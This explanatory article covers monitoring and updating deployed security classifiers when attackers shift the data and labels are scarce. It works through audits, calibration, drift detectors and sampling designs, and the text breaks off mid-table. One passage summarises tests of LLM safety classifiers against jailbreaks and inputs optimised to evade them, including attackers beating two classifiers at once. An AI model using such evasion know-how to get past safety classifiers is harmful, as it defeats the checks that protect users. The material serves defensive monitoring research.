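# Updating deployed classifiers from scarce labels when an adversary shifts the data

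## What does it mean to keep a deployed classifier up to date?

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes. In security, the two classes are usually malicious and harmless, and the items may be emails, card payments, phone apps or requests to a language model. Engineers train a classifier on past items whose true class they know. An algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until the classifier's output matches the known classes. The weights then stay fixed while the classifier sorts new items whose class nobody knows yet.

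A deployed classifier's answers tend to get worse over time. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a detector of malicious apps on one year of data. Its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months of use. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A detector they never updated missed an average of 38% of malware over seven years.

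Keeping a classifier up to date means detecting such a decline and correcting it. Both require labels. An item's label, also called "ground truth", is its true class, which comes from an expert, an investigation or a later event. Fresh labels are usually an operator's scarcest resource.

### A mail filter in numbers

Suppose a mail filter handles 100,000 messages a day, 2% of them malicious. It gives each message a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores being more suspicious, and flags those that score above a threshold. At the current threshold, it flags 90% of the malicious messages (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). One day's mail then divides as follows.

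| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Harmless | 980 | 97,020 | 98,000 |
| Total | 2,780 | 97,220 | 100,000 |

More than a third of the 2,780 alarms are false, even though the false positive rate is only 1%, because harmless mail is 49 times as common as malicious mail. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 65%. Accuracy, the share of all messages sorted correctly, is 98.8%, but this is nearly meaningless here because a filter that never flagged anything would reach 98%.

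The 2% is on the low side. Cloudflare (2025) found that 5.6% of the emails it analysed that year were malicious, with a usual range of 4% to 6%. The measured share jumped in October, which the company thinks was probably due to an improved classifier, so the figure also depends on the filter used to measure it.

Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 200 missed messages and add to the 980 false alarms. Fraud teams often use two thresholds, as Deng explains in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026). The system approves payments with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends those in between to an analyst.

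A threshold uses only the order of the scores. Reading a score as a probability also requires calibration, which means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the filter is well calibrated, about 70% of the messages with a score near 0.7 are malicious. A filter can rank messages well and still be badly calibrated.

Suppose, finally, that the operator can label 500 messages a week. This label budget covers one message in 1,400. A random sample of 500 would contain about ten malicious messages, of which the filter would already have flagged about nine and missed about one.

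### Why labels are scarce

Experts are slow and expensive. Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026), in *SEED*, a method for updating malware detectors, estimated that a typical analyst labels about 80 samples a day. At that rate, 500 labels take more than six working days. Emails are quicker to judge than program files, so a mail operator may do better. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, measured how much reviewers improve detection. With the false positive rate held at 0.5%, their system caught 72% of malware without reviewers, 77% with 10 reviews a day and 89% with 80. The reviewers were simulated using antivirus scans, and in the main experiment their only mistakes were those in the scans. When the simulated reviewers recognised only 90% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless files, detection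 with 80 reviews a day fell from 89% to 82%.

Labels also come late. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in one working card-fraud system, only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day; most took up to a week or ten days. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls the wait between decision and label the blind period and notes that it can last months or years for insurance claims. In malware analysis, much of the wait is a queue for analysts and for sandboxes, which are isolated machines where suspect files can run safely. In *Towards more realistic evaluations*, Botacin and Gomes simulated such queues and found that they gave attackers up to 75% more opportunity than experiments with instant labels suggest.

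Label delay also distorts evaluation. When Miller and colleagues trained their system on labels that had matured for months, measured detection rose from 72% to 91%, but no operator could have achieved that gain at the time. Missing labels can instead make a system look worse than it is. In the fraud cases of *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), accounts that the system had rightly flagged had no confirmed case against them, so they counted as false alarms and lowered measured precision.

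The most awkward problem is which items get labels. Fraud investigators check alerts. A payment that raised no alert gets a label only if the customer notices and complains, and some customers rarely read their statements, as *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out. Suppose reviewers at the mail filter likewise open only flagged messages and find that 65% are malicious. Attackers then add 1,000 messages a day of a new type that the filter lets through. The flagged pile still holds 2,780 messages, 1,800 of them malicious, even though recall has dropped from 90% to 60%.

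The remedy is to audit by labelling a random sample of items, including items the classifier let through. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) formalizes the difference. When the classifier's decisions determine which labels arrive, an estimate from those labels alone can be biased, while a random audit gives an unbiased estimate from a smaller sample. However, Deng points out that auditing a payment the system would have handled automatically takes reviewer time now, and the label may mature much later.

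### Three kinds of drift

Drift is change over time in the data a deployed classifier receives, or in the relation between items and their labels. Researchers divide it into three kinds, though the names vary. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, uses the terms data drift, label drift and concept drift.

Data drift is a change in the inputs. For example, the company opens an office in Lisbon and starts to receive mail in Portuguese. A given message is no more likely to be malicious than before, but the filter may have been trained on little Portuguese and may classify the new mail well or badly.

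In label drift, the share of each class changes, but malicious and harmless messages each look the same as before. If the malicious share rises from 2% to Cloudflare's 5.6%, recall stays at 90% and the false positive rate at 1%, because each is measured within a single class. Prati and de Faria prove this in general. Out of 100,000 messages, the filter now flags 5,984 and misses 560 malicious ones. Precision rises from 65% to 84%, and the error rate across all messages rises from 1.2% to 1.5%. An alarm tied to that error rate could go off even though the filter treats each class as before, which is a good reason to track recall and the false positive rate instead.

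Calibration, however, gets worse. Every message's odds of being malicious have increased by a factor of 2.9, so a score of 0.50 should now be 0.74.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between input and label. For example, links to a file-sharing service may be harmless until attackers start storing malware there, after which a message with the same features needs a different label. This is the hardest kind of change to detect. Solozobov notes that unlabelled data can reveal a change in the inputs and give partial evidence of a change in class shares, but if the input distribution stays the same, only labels can reveal a change in the relation. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022), in *MLDEMON*, a system for monitoring deployed models, add that even input changes can go undetected when each item has a great many features. Their system therefore obtains some labels throughout, and its guarantees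 assume smooth drift, meaning that the data change by at most a small amount per step.

The three kinds overlap. The new class share alone produced the corrected score of 0.74, so it also changed the relation between input and label.

### Drift with an adversary behind it

All of this can happen without an adversary. But spammers, fraudsters and malware authors want the filter to fail, and *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) gives three characteristics that distinguish the drift these attackers cause. First, only the malicious class changes. Second, the change depends on the deployed classifier, because attackers study it before trying to evade it. Third, attackers intend the change to defeat that classifier, so it matters only if performance drops.

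A simulated attack illustrates the process. The attacker starts from one sample and submits variants of it, searching outward in widening steps and noting which ones the classifier accepts as legitimate. The accepted variants become anchor points, which the attacker blends and alters with small random changes to produce a large, varied batch of new attacks. The attacker needs no inside knowledge of the classifier, only the ability to submit items and see the response.

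Adversarial drift is defined by its cause, and it can involve any mixture of the three kinds above. If spammers start disguising their messages as supplier invoices, the malicious share may stay at 2%, but an invoice becomes more likely to be malicious. The change in the inputs is easy to overlook, because even if attackers rewrote all 2,000 of their messages overnight, 98% of the mail would look the same as the day before.

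The first mark is an idealisation, because harmless items drift too. Amalapuram and colleagues point this out for software, where thousands of companies keep releasing new programs. A live stream therefore mixes ordinary and adversarial drift, and an operator who sees recall fall may not know which caused it.

Adversarial drift depends on the deployed filter. If the operator had deployed a different filter, the attackers would have found different gaps and the mail would have changed differently. This matters for updating because each update gives attackers a new filter to evade, so a record of past drift describes attacks on a filter that may no longer be in place. Whether such drift is smooth is an empirical question.

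### What the operator can update

An operator with 500 labels a week can use them to estimate the filter's performance, adjust its threshold or calibration, choose a model, or update the model's weights. Each use needs more labels than the one before, roughly because the labels have to determine more.

The operator can update the estimate of the filter's performance without changing the filter. For example, they might audit some mail and conclude that recall is now closer to 70% than 90%. This alone does not protect users any better, but the operator needs the estimate to judge whether any of the more demanding steps is worth taking and whether the last one worked.

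The next step changes how the operator uses the scores. Moving the threshold means setting one number. Recalibration restores the agreement between scores and frequencies without retraining. Its simplest form, intercept recalibration, also needs only one number, a constant added to the log-odds of every score. A second number, the slope, can stretch or compress the scores.

The best evidence for trying recalibration before refitting the whole model comes from medicine, where there is no adversary. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) froze a risk score fitted to 2015 data and applied it to four later surveys of US students. Its ability to rank students by risk hardly changed, but it overestimated average risk in three of the four surveys. With 250 new labels, refitting the whole model made the ranking worse,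 and recalibrating only the intercept beat refitting in all 50 paired repetitions. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* similarly reports that refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed substantially more data.

Two things limit how far this carries over to the mail filter. First, Ma and colleagues needed 2,000 labels before intercept recalibration met their calibration standard in at least 92% of repetitions, and about 10% of the students in their data were positive cases. If 2% of mail is malicious, the operator would need to label about 10,000 random messages to collect as many positives, which would use twenty weeks of the labeling budget. The second, more basic limit is that intercept recalibration leaves the messages in the same order. If attackers have found a style of message that scores 0.05, and tens of thousands of harmless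 messages also score 0.05, no threshold will separate the two.

In that case the operator needs a different ordering, and the easier way to get one is to switch to another finished model, such as last month's filter, an older version or a vendor's product. The labels then only have to show which candidate does best on current mail, a much smaller task than setting weights. Old models can be worth keeping because old attacks return; Amalapuram and colleagues note that malware families persist and reappear. But all the candidates may miss a new attack.

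The remaining option is retraining, which changes the model's weights. It can teach the filter something no candidate has learned, but it depends most heavily on the labels. Training on new attacks can erase what the model had learned about earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Regulated firms must also validate a new model before they release it, which adds to the delay. Sethi and Kantardzic describe attacks that copy harmless items so closely that the existing features no longer separate the classes. Retraining on more labels does not help in that case, and engineers have to find new features.

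## What can be learned without new labels?

Before anyone labels a message, the mail operator has the messages and 100,000 new scores a day. Several methods use these to estimate how well the filter is working. They take almost no resources to run, but each relies on older labels and on an assumption about what has stayed the same since those labels were collected. An attacker who can break that assumption can make the estimate wrong.

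### An attack that leaves the flags unchanged

Suppose attackers keep sending their usual 2,000 malicious messages a day and add 2,000 in a new disguise, all of which get through. If total volume stays at 100,000, malicious mail rises from 2% to 4% of the total. Recall falls from 90% to 45%.

| | Before | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages flagged | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 980 | 960 |
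| All messages flagged | 2,780 | 2,760 |
| Precision | 65% | 65% |
| Malicious messages let through | 200 | 2,200 |

The number of flagged messages falls by 20, which is less than its random day-to-day variation. As in the earlier example of a new type of malicious mail, reviewers of flagged messages see nothing wrong, but the filter lets through eleven times as many malicious messages as before. A random audit would expose the problem quickly, because a sample of 500 would be expected to contain eleven missed malicious messages instead of one.

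*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds the same limit for methods that set a separate threshold for each class. If the relation between old and new data can change in any way, the right thresholds can be determined from a labelled sample of current data but not from unlabelled items, which show only how the inputs have moved.

### Estimating accuracy from the classifier's own confidence

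Calibrated scores give an estimate of the filter's errors. A flagged message with a score of 0.7 adds 0.7 to the expected number of correct alarms and 0.3 to the expected number of false alarms. A message that the filter lets through with a score of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the expected number of misses.

Let A be the sum of all scores at or above the threshold and B the sum of all scores below it. A estimates how many malicious messages the filter caught, and B estimates how many it missed, so estimated recall is A / (A + B). On a normal day at the mail filter, A is 1,800 and B is 200, which gives the correct recall of 90%. Estimated precision is A divided by the number of flagged messages. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) describes these sums, which come from the open-source monitoring library NannyML. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification* (2025) extends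 the method by deriving a probability distribution for each count, which gives a confidence interval for recall or precision.

The simplest estimator of this kind averages the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues proved in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (2024) that this average is an unbiased estimate of accuracy if the confidence is calibrated on the current data, and that it converges on the true value as the sample grows. They also simulated drift for seven kinds of classifier by raising the share of hard cases near the boundary between the classes. In one scenario, the best achievable accuracy fell from about 92% to 89%. On batches of 500 unlabelled items, the estimator was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points with raw confidence and 1.3 with recalibrated confidence. The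 accuracy of 500 random items varies by about one point through chance alone, so the recalibrated estimator had little room to improve.

In these simulations, Kivimäki and colleagues changed the mix of inputs but kept the relation between input and label fixed, because all confidence-based estimators eventually fail when that relation changes (concept drift). *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a fixed relation as the common assumption of performance estimation methods, including those that give more weight to old labelled items resembling current traffic.

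Calibration typically gets worse even when only the inputs change (Kivimäki, 2025, *Confidence-based monitoring*). *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method that adapts the calibration to the current inputs. The method still needs the relation between input and label to stay the same.

The disguised mail breaks that relation. On a normal day, messages below the threshold have an average score of about 0.002. If the 2,000 disguised messages score like the rest, they raise the estimated number of misses by only about four, so the estimated recall stays at 90% even though all 2,000 reach users' inboxes.

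### Alarms on the distribution of scores

An operator can also test whether recent scores differ from a reference sample, without estimating accuracy. A common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest difference, across all cut-offs, between the share of recent scores below the cut-off and the share of reference scores below it. An alarm goes off when the statistic exceeds a limit that unchanged traffic rarely reaches.

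Such an alarm is a good guide to performance only if a loss of accuracy changes the scores and little else does, and neither condition is certain to hold. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) present a test, developed at American Express, that compares batches of inputs directly. Like any test without labels, it misses concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) adds that two shifts of equal size can have opposite effects, depending on whether they move items into or out of the region where the classifier makes mistakes.

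The most detailed test of score alarms in a security setting is in Leong (2026), *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. Leong monitored four safety classifiers, which screen requests to language models for harmful content. Two were small models that Leong had fine-tuned, called DeBERTa and Text-Moderation here, and two were much larger language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts from one of five altered collections. These included paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish, and known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Leong ran every combination of classifier and collection with 20 random seeds and two window sizes, for 800 runs in total.

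The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of runs, where success meant raising an alarm only after the change and none on a parallel stream without a change. It never missed a change, and all the failures were false alarms, either before the change or in the parallel stream. With a window of 100 prompts, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The delay depended on the combination of classifier and change. For example, paraphrased requests took about 28 prompts to detect with DeBERTa and about 86 with ShieldGemma.

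Between 2.0% and 9.5% of the unchanged streams set off an alarm, depending on the classifier. These streams all came from one source of harmless prompts. When Leong mixed in harmless prompts from other sources, such as creative writing and code, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm limit on a representative mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. An operator therefore needs reference traffic that is as varied as real traffic, and must update it as harmless use changes.

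Leong cautions that the experiment measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy. The streams switch from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so even a perfect classifier would give much higher scores and the monitor would raise an alarm. The 86.8% is therefore evidence only that the monitor detects a new kind of traffic.

The change was also far larger than most attacks, because it replaced all the traffic at once. In another simulation, with DeBERTa, the KS monitor detected the change in at least 80% of streams only when about 20% of prompts were altered. A cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate with only 4% altered, after about 930 prompts. But its false alarm rate on mixed traffic was 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two rates.

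The disguised messages in the mail example make up 2% of the traffic. With 100,000 scores a day, the mail operator could use much larger windows than Leong's monitor and detect much smaller changes. Larger windows would help if the disguised messages had unusual scores, though they would also pick up more harmless variation. If the messages score like ordinary mail, the operator can't detect them from scores at any sample size.

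Leong's evasion tests, which come close to this situation, used a small set of harmful inputs altered until DeBERTa scored them as harmless. DeBERTa's own score monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Comparing DeBERTa's scores with those of a second classifier that the attack had not targeted worked much better. In a larger test, this comparison caught 76% of evasive inputs with one second classifier and 94% with another. But an attacker who could optimise against both classifiers often got past both. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes this as a general pattern, in which detectors that look convincing against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows about them.

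### Carrying an old calibration forward

An operator who labelled a sample last year may want to combine those labels with this week's scores. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) examines when this works. The paper focuses on estimating prevalence, the share of items in a class, but the same reasoning applies to recall because both depend on the joint distribution of scores and labels.

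In the first phase, calibration, the operator labels a sample and fits a calibration curve, which gives the share of malicious items at each score. In the second phase, extrapolation, the operator has new scores but no new labels, and must assume that some property of the old data still holds.

An operator can estimate the number of malicious messages without new labels by assuming that the calibration curve is stable. Under this assumption, if 30% of messages with a score of 0.4 were malicious last year, 30% of messages with that score are malicious now, and only the number of messages at each score may change. The operator uses the old curve to convert each new score into a probability, then adds up the probabilities.

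The alternative is to assume stable class-conditional densities, which means that the scores within each class, malicious or harmless, are distributed as before. Only the proportions of the two classes may change. The operator then looks for the mixture of the two old score distributions that best matches the new one.

Wu and Resnick tested both assumptions on simulated data in which they controlled what stayed stable. They used a strong classifier, whose scores separate the classes well, and a weak one.

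| What stayed stable | Classifier | True share | Estimate assuming stable densities | Estimate assuming a stable curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densities | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Densities | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave a good estimate under the right assumption. The wrong assumption made the strong classifier's estimates a few percentage points worse and the weak classifier's useless.

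With real data, the operator does not know which row applies. Wu and Resnick labelled about 1,150 comments from each of three social media platforms and used them to estimate the share of toxic comments in every week of 2022. The choice of assumption affected the results far more than sampling error did. Towards the end of the year, whether Twitter or Reddit appeared more toxic depended on that choice.

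Assuming stable densities seems natural for spam. Wu and Resnick recommend this assumption where an item's class causes its features, as a disease causes symptoms, and a spammer's purpose similarly shapes the message. The assumption works if spammers only send more of the same kind of mail. With recall fixed at 90% and the false positive rate at 1%, the malicious share equals (flag rate − 0.01) / 0.89. In the earlier example of label drift, the filter flagged 5,984 messages when malicious mail rose to 5.6%, and the formula recovers that share exactly.

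Attackers disguise malicious messages to lower their scores, and when this works, the densities are no longer stable. In the attack above, the filter flags 2.76% of mail, so the formula estimates a malicious share of 1.98%, when the true share is 4%. Matching the whole distribution of scores does no better if the disguised messages score like harmless ones.

Assuming instead that the calibration curve is stable does not correct the estimate. The curve depends on the ratio of malicious to harmless messages at each score, so it rises at low scores when attackers add malicious messages there and harmless mail stays roughly the same. Below the threshold, the malicious share goes from 0.2% to 2.3%, while above it the share stays at 65%. The old curve is therefore still accurate for the flagged messages, which reviewers see, but too low for the unflagged messages, which they do not see.

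Wu and Resnick suggest two checks. The operator can repeat the estimate with an independent classifier and see which assumption gives similar estimates with both classifiers. This may expose a disguise designed for one filter, much as the second classifier did in Leong's tests. The operator can also label a second sample from later data to test directly which property has stayed stable, but that takes new labels.

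Leong tried a different way of reusing old labels, based on conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible classes instead of a single answer. It uses labelled examples to decide which classes to include, so that the set contains the true class at least 90% of the time. The system abstains if the set contains both classes or neither. The 90% guarantee requires new items to resemble the labelled ones, so after an alarm Leong tried to restore it by giving more weight to old examples that resembled the new traffic.

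To find the weights, Leong trained a simple model to tell old inputs from new ones using each classifier's internal representation of an input, a list of 768 to 4,096 numbers. With only a few hundred examples, the model could separate old from new perfectly for three of the four classifiers. It therefore rated every old example as unlike the new traffic, and every weight fell to the minimum Leong had set. Equal weights have the same effect as no reweighting, and nothing in the system's output signalled the failure. When the prompts switched to paraphrased harmful requests, the share of Llama Guard's sets that contained the true class dropped from 89% to about 18%, and the adaptation recovered less than two percentage points.

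On the collection of known jailbreaks, compressing each representation to 32 numbers raised the share of prediction sets containing the true class from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. These gains are hard to generalise, because all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful. The theory behind the reweighting allows the inputs to change but doesn't cover a complete reversal of the classes. Online conformal methods avoid the reweighting by adjusting their sets as new labels arrive.

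### Following a gradual change step by step

If drift is smooth, an operator can carry old labels forward in many small steps. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called IUPM. It starts from one labelled batch and links each later batch to the one before it using optimal transport, which matches two sets of items so that the total distance between matched items is as small as possible. These links connect each current item, through the batches in between, to some of the original labelled items. If 80% of the links, by weight, lead to harmless items and the rest to malicious ones, IUPM treats the current item as 80% likely to be harmless. It then estimates the classifier's accuracy by comparing the classifier's answers with these inferred labels.

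The method requires that inputs move only a little between batches and that matched items close together have similar labels. Koebler and colleagues proved that the estimate's error is at most the sum of L × ε over all steps so far, where ε bounds how far the inputs move in one step and L bounds how quickly labels can change with distance. This bound grows with every step, so the estimate can become less reliable the longer it goes without new labels.

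IUPM therefore also measures the uncertainty of its loss estimates. When an item's links lead to original items with conflicting labels, its estimated loss has a large standard deviation. If the average standard deviation over a batch exceeds 0.1, the system requests true labels for the most uncertain items.

In one experiment, two crescent-shaped classes rotated by 2° per step for 100 steps. IUPM's estimates of a neural network's accuracy were off by an average of 10 percentage points, compared with 23 points for matching each batch directly to the original one and at least 35 for confidence-based methods. Labeling half the items in a batch whenever uncertainty passed the limit cut IUPM's error to about 2 points. Across the synthetic datasets, 10 to 15 rounds of labeling were needed in 100 steps when IUPM chose the items, compared with 19 to 35 when they were chosen at random or by a rival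 method.

The advantage was smaller on photographs that the researchers gradually blurred, rotated or otherwise altered. IUPM's average error was 5.4 points, against 6.6 for the best confidence-based method, and it was not the best on every alteration. The researchers also tested real drift in American yearbook portraits, using a classifier trained on portraits from the early 1930s to tell male from female students. Its accuracy stayed almost constant until 1966, then dropped sharply and partly recovered by 1996. Only IUPM tracked the drop, which the researchers link to male students' hairstyles around 1980 resembling those of female students in the 1930s.

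Labelling half of a 200-message batch could be manageable for the mail filter, since it would take 100 labels, a fifth of the weekly budget. But the whole batch would contain only about four malicious messages, which is very few to match.

Disguised messages would cause a more serious problem. If attackers imitate supplier invoices, IUPM matches their messages to the closest earlier ones, which are real invoices labelled harmless. Because the matched labels agree, the measured uncertainty is low and the system doesn't request labels for the new messages. The matching also gives every original item the same total weight, so the inferred share of malicious mail stays at its initial 2% until new labels correct it. Koebler and colleagues designed IUPM for gradual change and acknowledge that it may not suit other kinds.

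## How many labels are needed, and when should they be bought?

A random audit of the messages the mail filter let through exposes the attack that left the filter's flags unchanged. Reviewers already open the flagged messages, so the operator can use all 500 weekly labels on the audit. It should find about one miss in a normal week and about eleven in a week during the attack.

### Reading the audit

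Suppose the operator raises an alarm when an audit finds five or more misses. In normal conditions, chance produces that many about once in 240 weeks. During the attack, the audit finds at least five in almost 99% of weeks. A smaller attack is much harder to detect. If attackers add only 200 disguised messages a day, recall falls from 90% to 82%, but the audit should find just two misses instead of one, so the alarm goes off in about 6% of weeks.

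Measuring recall takes more labels than noticing that it has collapsed. If the audit finds one miss, the 95% confidence interval for the number of malicious messages let through each day runs from 5 to almost 1,100, so recall could be between 62% and nearly 100%. If it finds eleven misses, the interval for recall is 32% to 63%. To measure normal recall to within 5 percentage points, the operator would need about 6,000 labels, or twelve weeks of the budget.

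Spreading the labels over the week also helps the operator detect attacks sooner. If reviewers label all 500 messages on Mondays, an attack that starts on Monday evening goes unseen for a week. If they instead label 71 a day, they should find about 1.6 misses a day during the attack and reach five misses in about three days. Random timing also makes it harder for attackers to send their mail between audits. However, checking the count every day makes a false alarm more likely, a problem that anytime-valid bounds are designed to solve.

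These figures assume that reviewers make no mistakes. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. They point out that when violations are rare, harmless items labelled as violations distort the estimate far more than overlooked violations do. A mail reviewer who wrongly labels one in every 500 harmless messages as malicious would double the apparent number of misses in a normal week. At the 5% error rate that Miller and colleagues gave their simulated reviewers, an audit of 500 messages would count about 25 harmless ones as misses, more than twice the number of real misses during the attack.

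An operator who knows how often the labeller errs can correct the measured rate. If the labeller recognises a share r of malicious items and calls a share f of harmless items malicious, the corrected rate is (measured rate − f) / (r − f). Dobi and colleagues estimate r and f by having people check a random part of the same sample.

Pinterest has far more labels than the mail operator because a large language model produces them, at about 5% of the cost of human review. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, the company can typically detect a relative change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. A mail operator could try the same approach, but would need to check whether the language model also misses messages disguised well enough to pass the filter.

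### Choosing which messages to label

Most labels in a plain random audit go to obviously harmless messages. Importance sampling uses more of them on messages where mistakes are likely, then corrects for the uneven selection. If a message was four times as likely to be picked as in a plain random audit and turns out to be malicious, it counts as a quarter of a miss. This keeps the estimate unbiased as long as every message that could be a miss has some chance of selection.

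Stratified sampling divides the messages into groups, called strata, and labels a set number in each, so that no group is over- or underrepresented by chance. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines this with importance sampling. It gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size, and within a stratum it favours items whose scores suggest an error. The estimated error rate is the average of the strata's corrected rates, weighted by stratum size.

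The two Amazon researchers simulated audits on six datasets and compared each design with plain random sampling. The table shows each design's relative efficiency, which is the mean squared error of plain random sampling divided by that of the design, so values above 1 are improvements.

| Data | Classifier's error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary records | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
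| Proprietary records | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast tumours | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit defaults | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The first row is closest to the mail filter. An efficiency of 6.32 means that 500 well-chosen labels gave as accurate an estimate as about 3,160 random ones. The gains were smaller where errors were common. On the tumour data, importance sampling alone did worse than random sampling because the scores predicted the errors poorly, and stratification made up for this. The combined method isn't always best, as the second row shows, and the published results are selected examples from a larger set of strata and weightings. An operator would have to choose a design without knowing how well it will work.

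Weighting the sample by score works badly when messages are disguised. Suppose 5,000 of the passed messages have relatively high scores and contain 150 of the normal 200 misses, and the operator uses half the labels on this group and half on the rest. On a normal day, this reduces the variance of the estimated number of misses by a factor of 1.8 compared with random sampling. During the attack, when the operator most needs a precise estimate, all 2,000 disguised messages fall into the low-scoring group. The estimate is still unbiased, but its variance is about 1.8 times that of random sampling.

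Pinterest's experience supports both points. Its daily sample favours content with many views and a high risk score, and in production the score weighting raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. Adding a small constant to every score keeps low-scoring content in the sample. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores less informative in a simulation, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but its confidence interval widened by up to 63%. Overweighting the scores by raising them to the fourth power also widened the interval, to 2.9 times its width with unchanged scores.

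### Three policies for buying labels

A fixed weekly audit costs as much in a quiet month as during an attack. MLDemon, the system that Ginart and colleagues built, decides for each arriving item whether to buy its label, while keeping a running estimate of the classifier's accuracy. They judge a policy by its combined loss:

L = cQ + R

The loss is cQ + R, where c is the price of labels, Q is the share of items labelled and R is the monitoring risk, which is the average gap between estimated and true accuracy. If a policy labels 5% of items and its estimate is off by 4 percentage points on average, the loss is 0.09 at a price of 1. In another version, the operator only wants to know whether accuracy is above a limit ρ. An error then counts only if the estimate and the true accuracy are on opposite sides of ρ, and it counts more the further the true accuracy is from ρ.

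No policy can guarantee a low loss if the data may change in any way at any time. Ginart and colleagues therefore assume smooth drift, meaning that the probability of any event changes by at most Δ from one item to the next. Accuracy can therefore also change by at most Δ per item. They argue that this assumption is realistic because many systems handle hundreds or thousands of requests an hour, while many real changes take days or weeks.

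Two of the three policies compared are periodic querying and Request-and-Reverify. Periodic querying buys a batch of labels at regular intervals and uses the average result until the next batch. Request-and-Reverify, which comes from earlier work, buys a batch only when a test on the unlabelled data, such as a KS test on the classifier's confidence, raises an alarm.

MLDemon combines the two. It ranks the current alarm signal against all earlier ones and buys labels more often when the signal is unusually high. Even when the signal is low, the gap between labels never exceeds a maximum that depends on Δ and on the error the operator will tolerate. The label budget sets the minimum gap.

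The researchers tested the policies on eight streams of 1,000 to 20,000 items, including an email inbox from the early 2000s, typing patterns, Australian weather, faces with and without masks, and two synthetic streams. They compared the policies on each stream over a range of label budgets, using three versions of the monitoring risk, and MLDemon did best in 19 of the 24 comparisons. Averaged over the streams, its combined loss at a label price of 1 was 0.101, compared with 0.127 for buying labels in response to alarms and 0.171 for periodic querying.

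When the researchers replaced the alarm signal with random noise, the alarm-only policy did much worse on most streams. But MLDemon did better with noise than with the KS test on four of the five streams where they tried both, so its lead over periodic querying can't be due mainly to a good alarm. MLDemon probably leads because it spreads its labels out and updates its estimate with each one, whereas periodic querying relies on a batch of labels that goes out of date.

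MLDemon could also label up to 15% of the items in its streams, while the mail operator can label only about 0.07% of its mail (one item in 1,400).

### How far apart labels can be

The maximum gap follows from two sources of error. The first is chance, because the estimate is an average over the last n labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, this error exceeds √(ln(2/ε) / 2n) with a probability of at most ε, where ε is also the error the operator will tolerate. The other source is age. If the labels are k items apart, their average age is about nk/2 items, and accuracy may have changed by Δ with each item, so the estimate can be out of date by up to nkΔ/2. Setting the sum of the two errors equal to ε gives the longest allowable gap:

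k = (ε − √(ln(2/ε) / 2n)) / (nΔ/2)

For a window of 500 labels, a tolerance of 0.1 and Δ = 0.000001, the chance error is 0.055, which leaves 0.045 for error from the labels' age. Dividing 0.045 by (500 × 0.000001 / 2) gives a gap of about 181 items. The table shows how the result depends on Δ when 100,000 messages arrive each day.

| Assumed Δ | Largest possible change in accuracy per day | Longest gap | Labels per day |
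|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 1 percentage point | 1,811 items | 55 |
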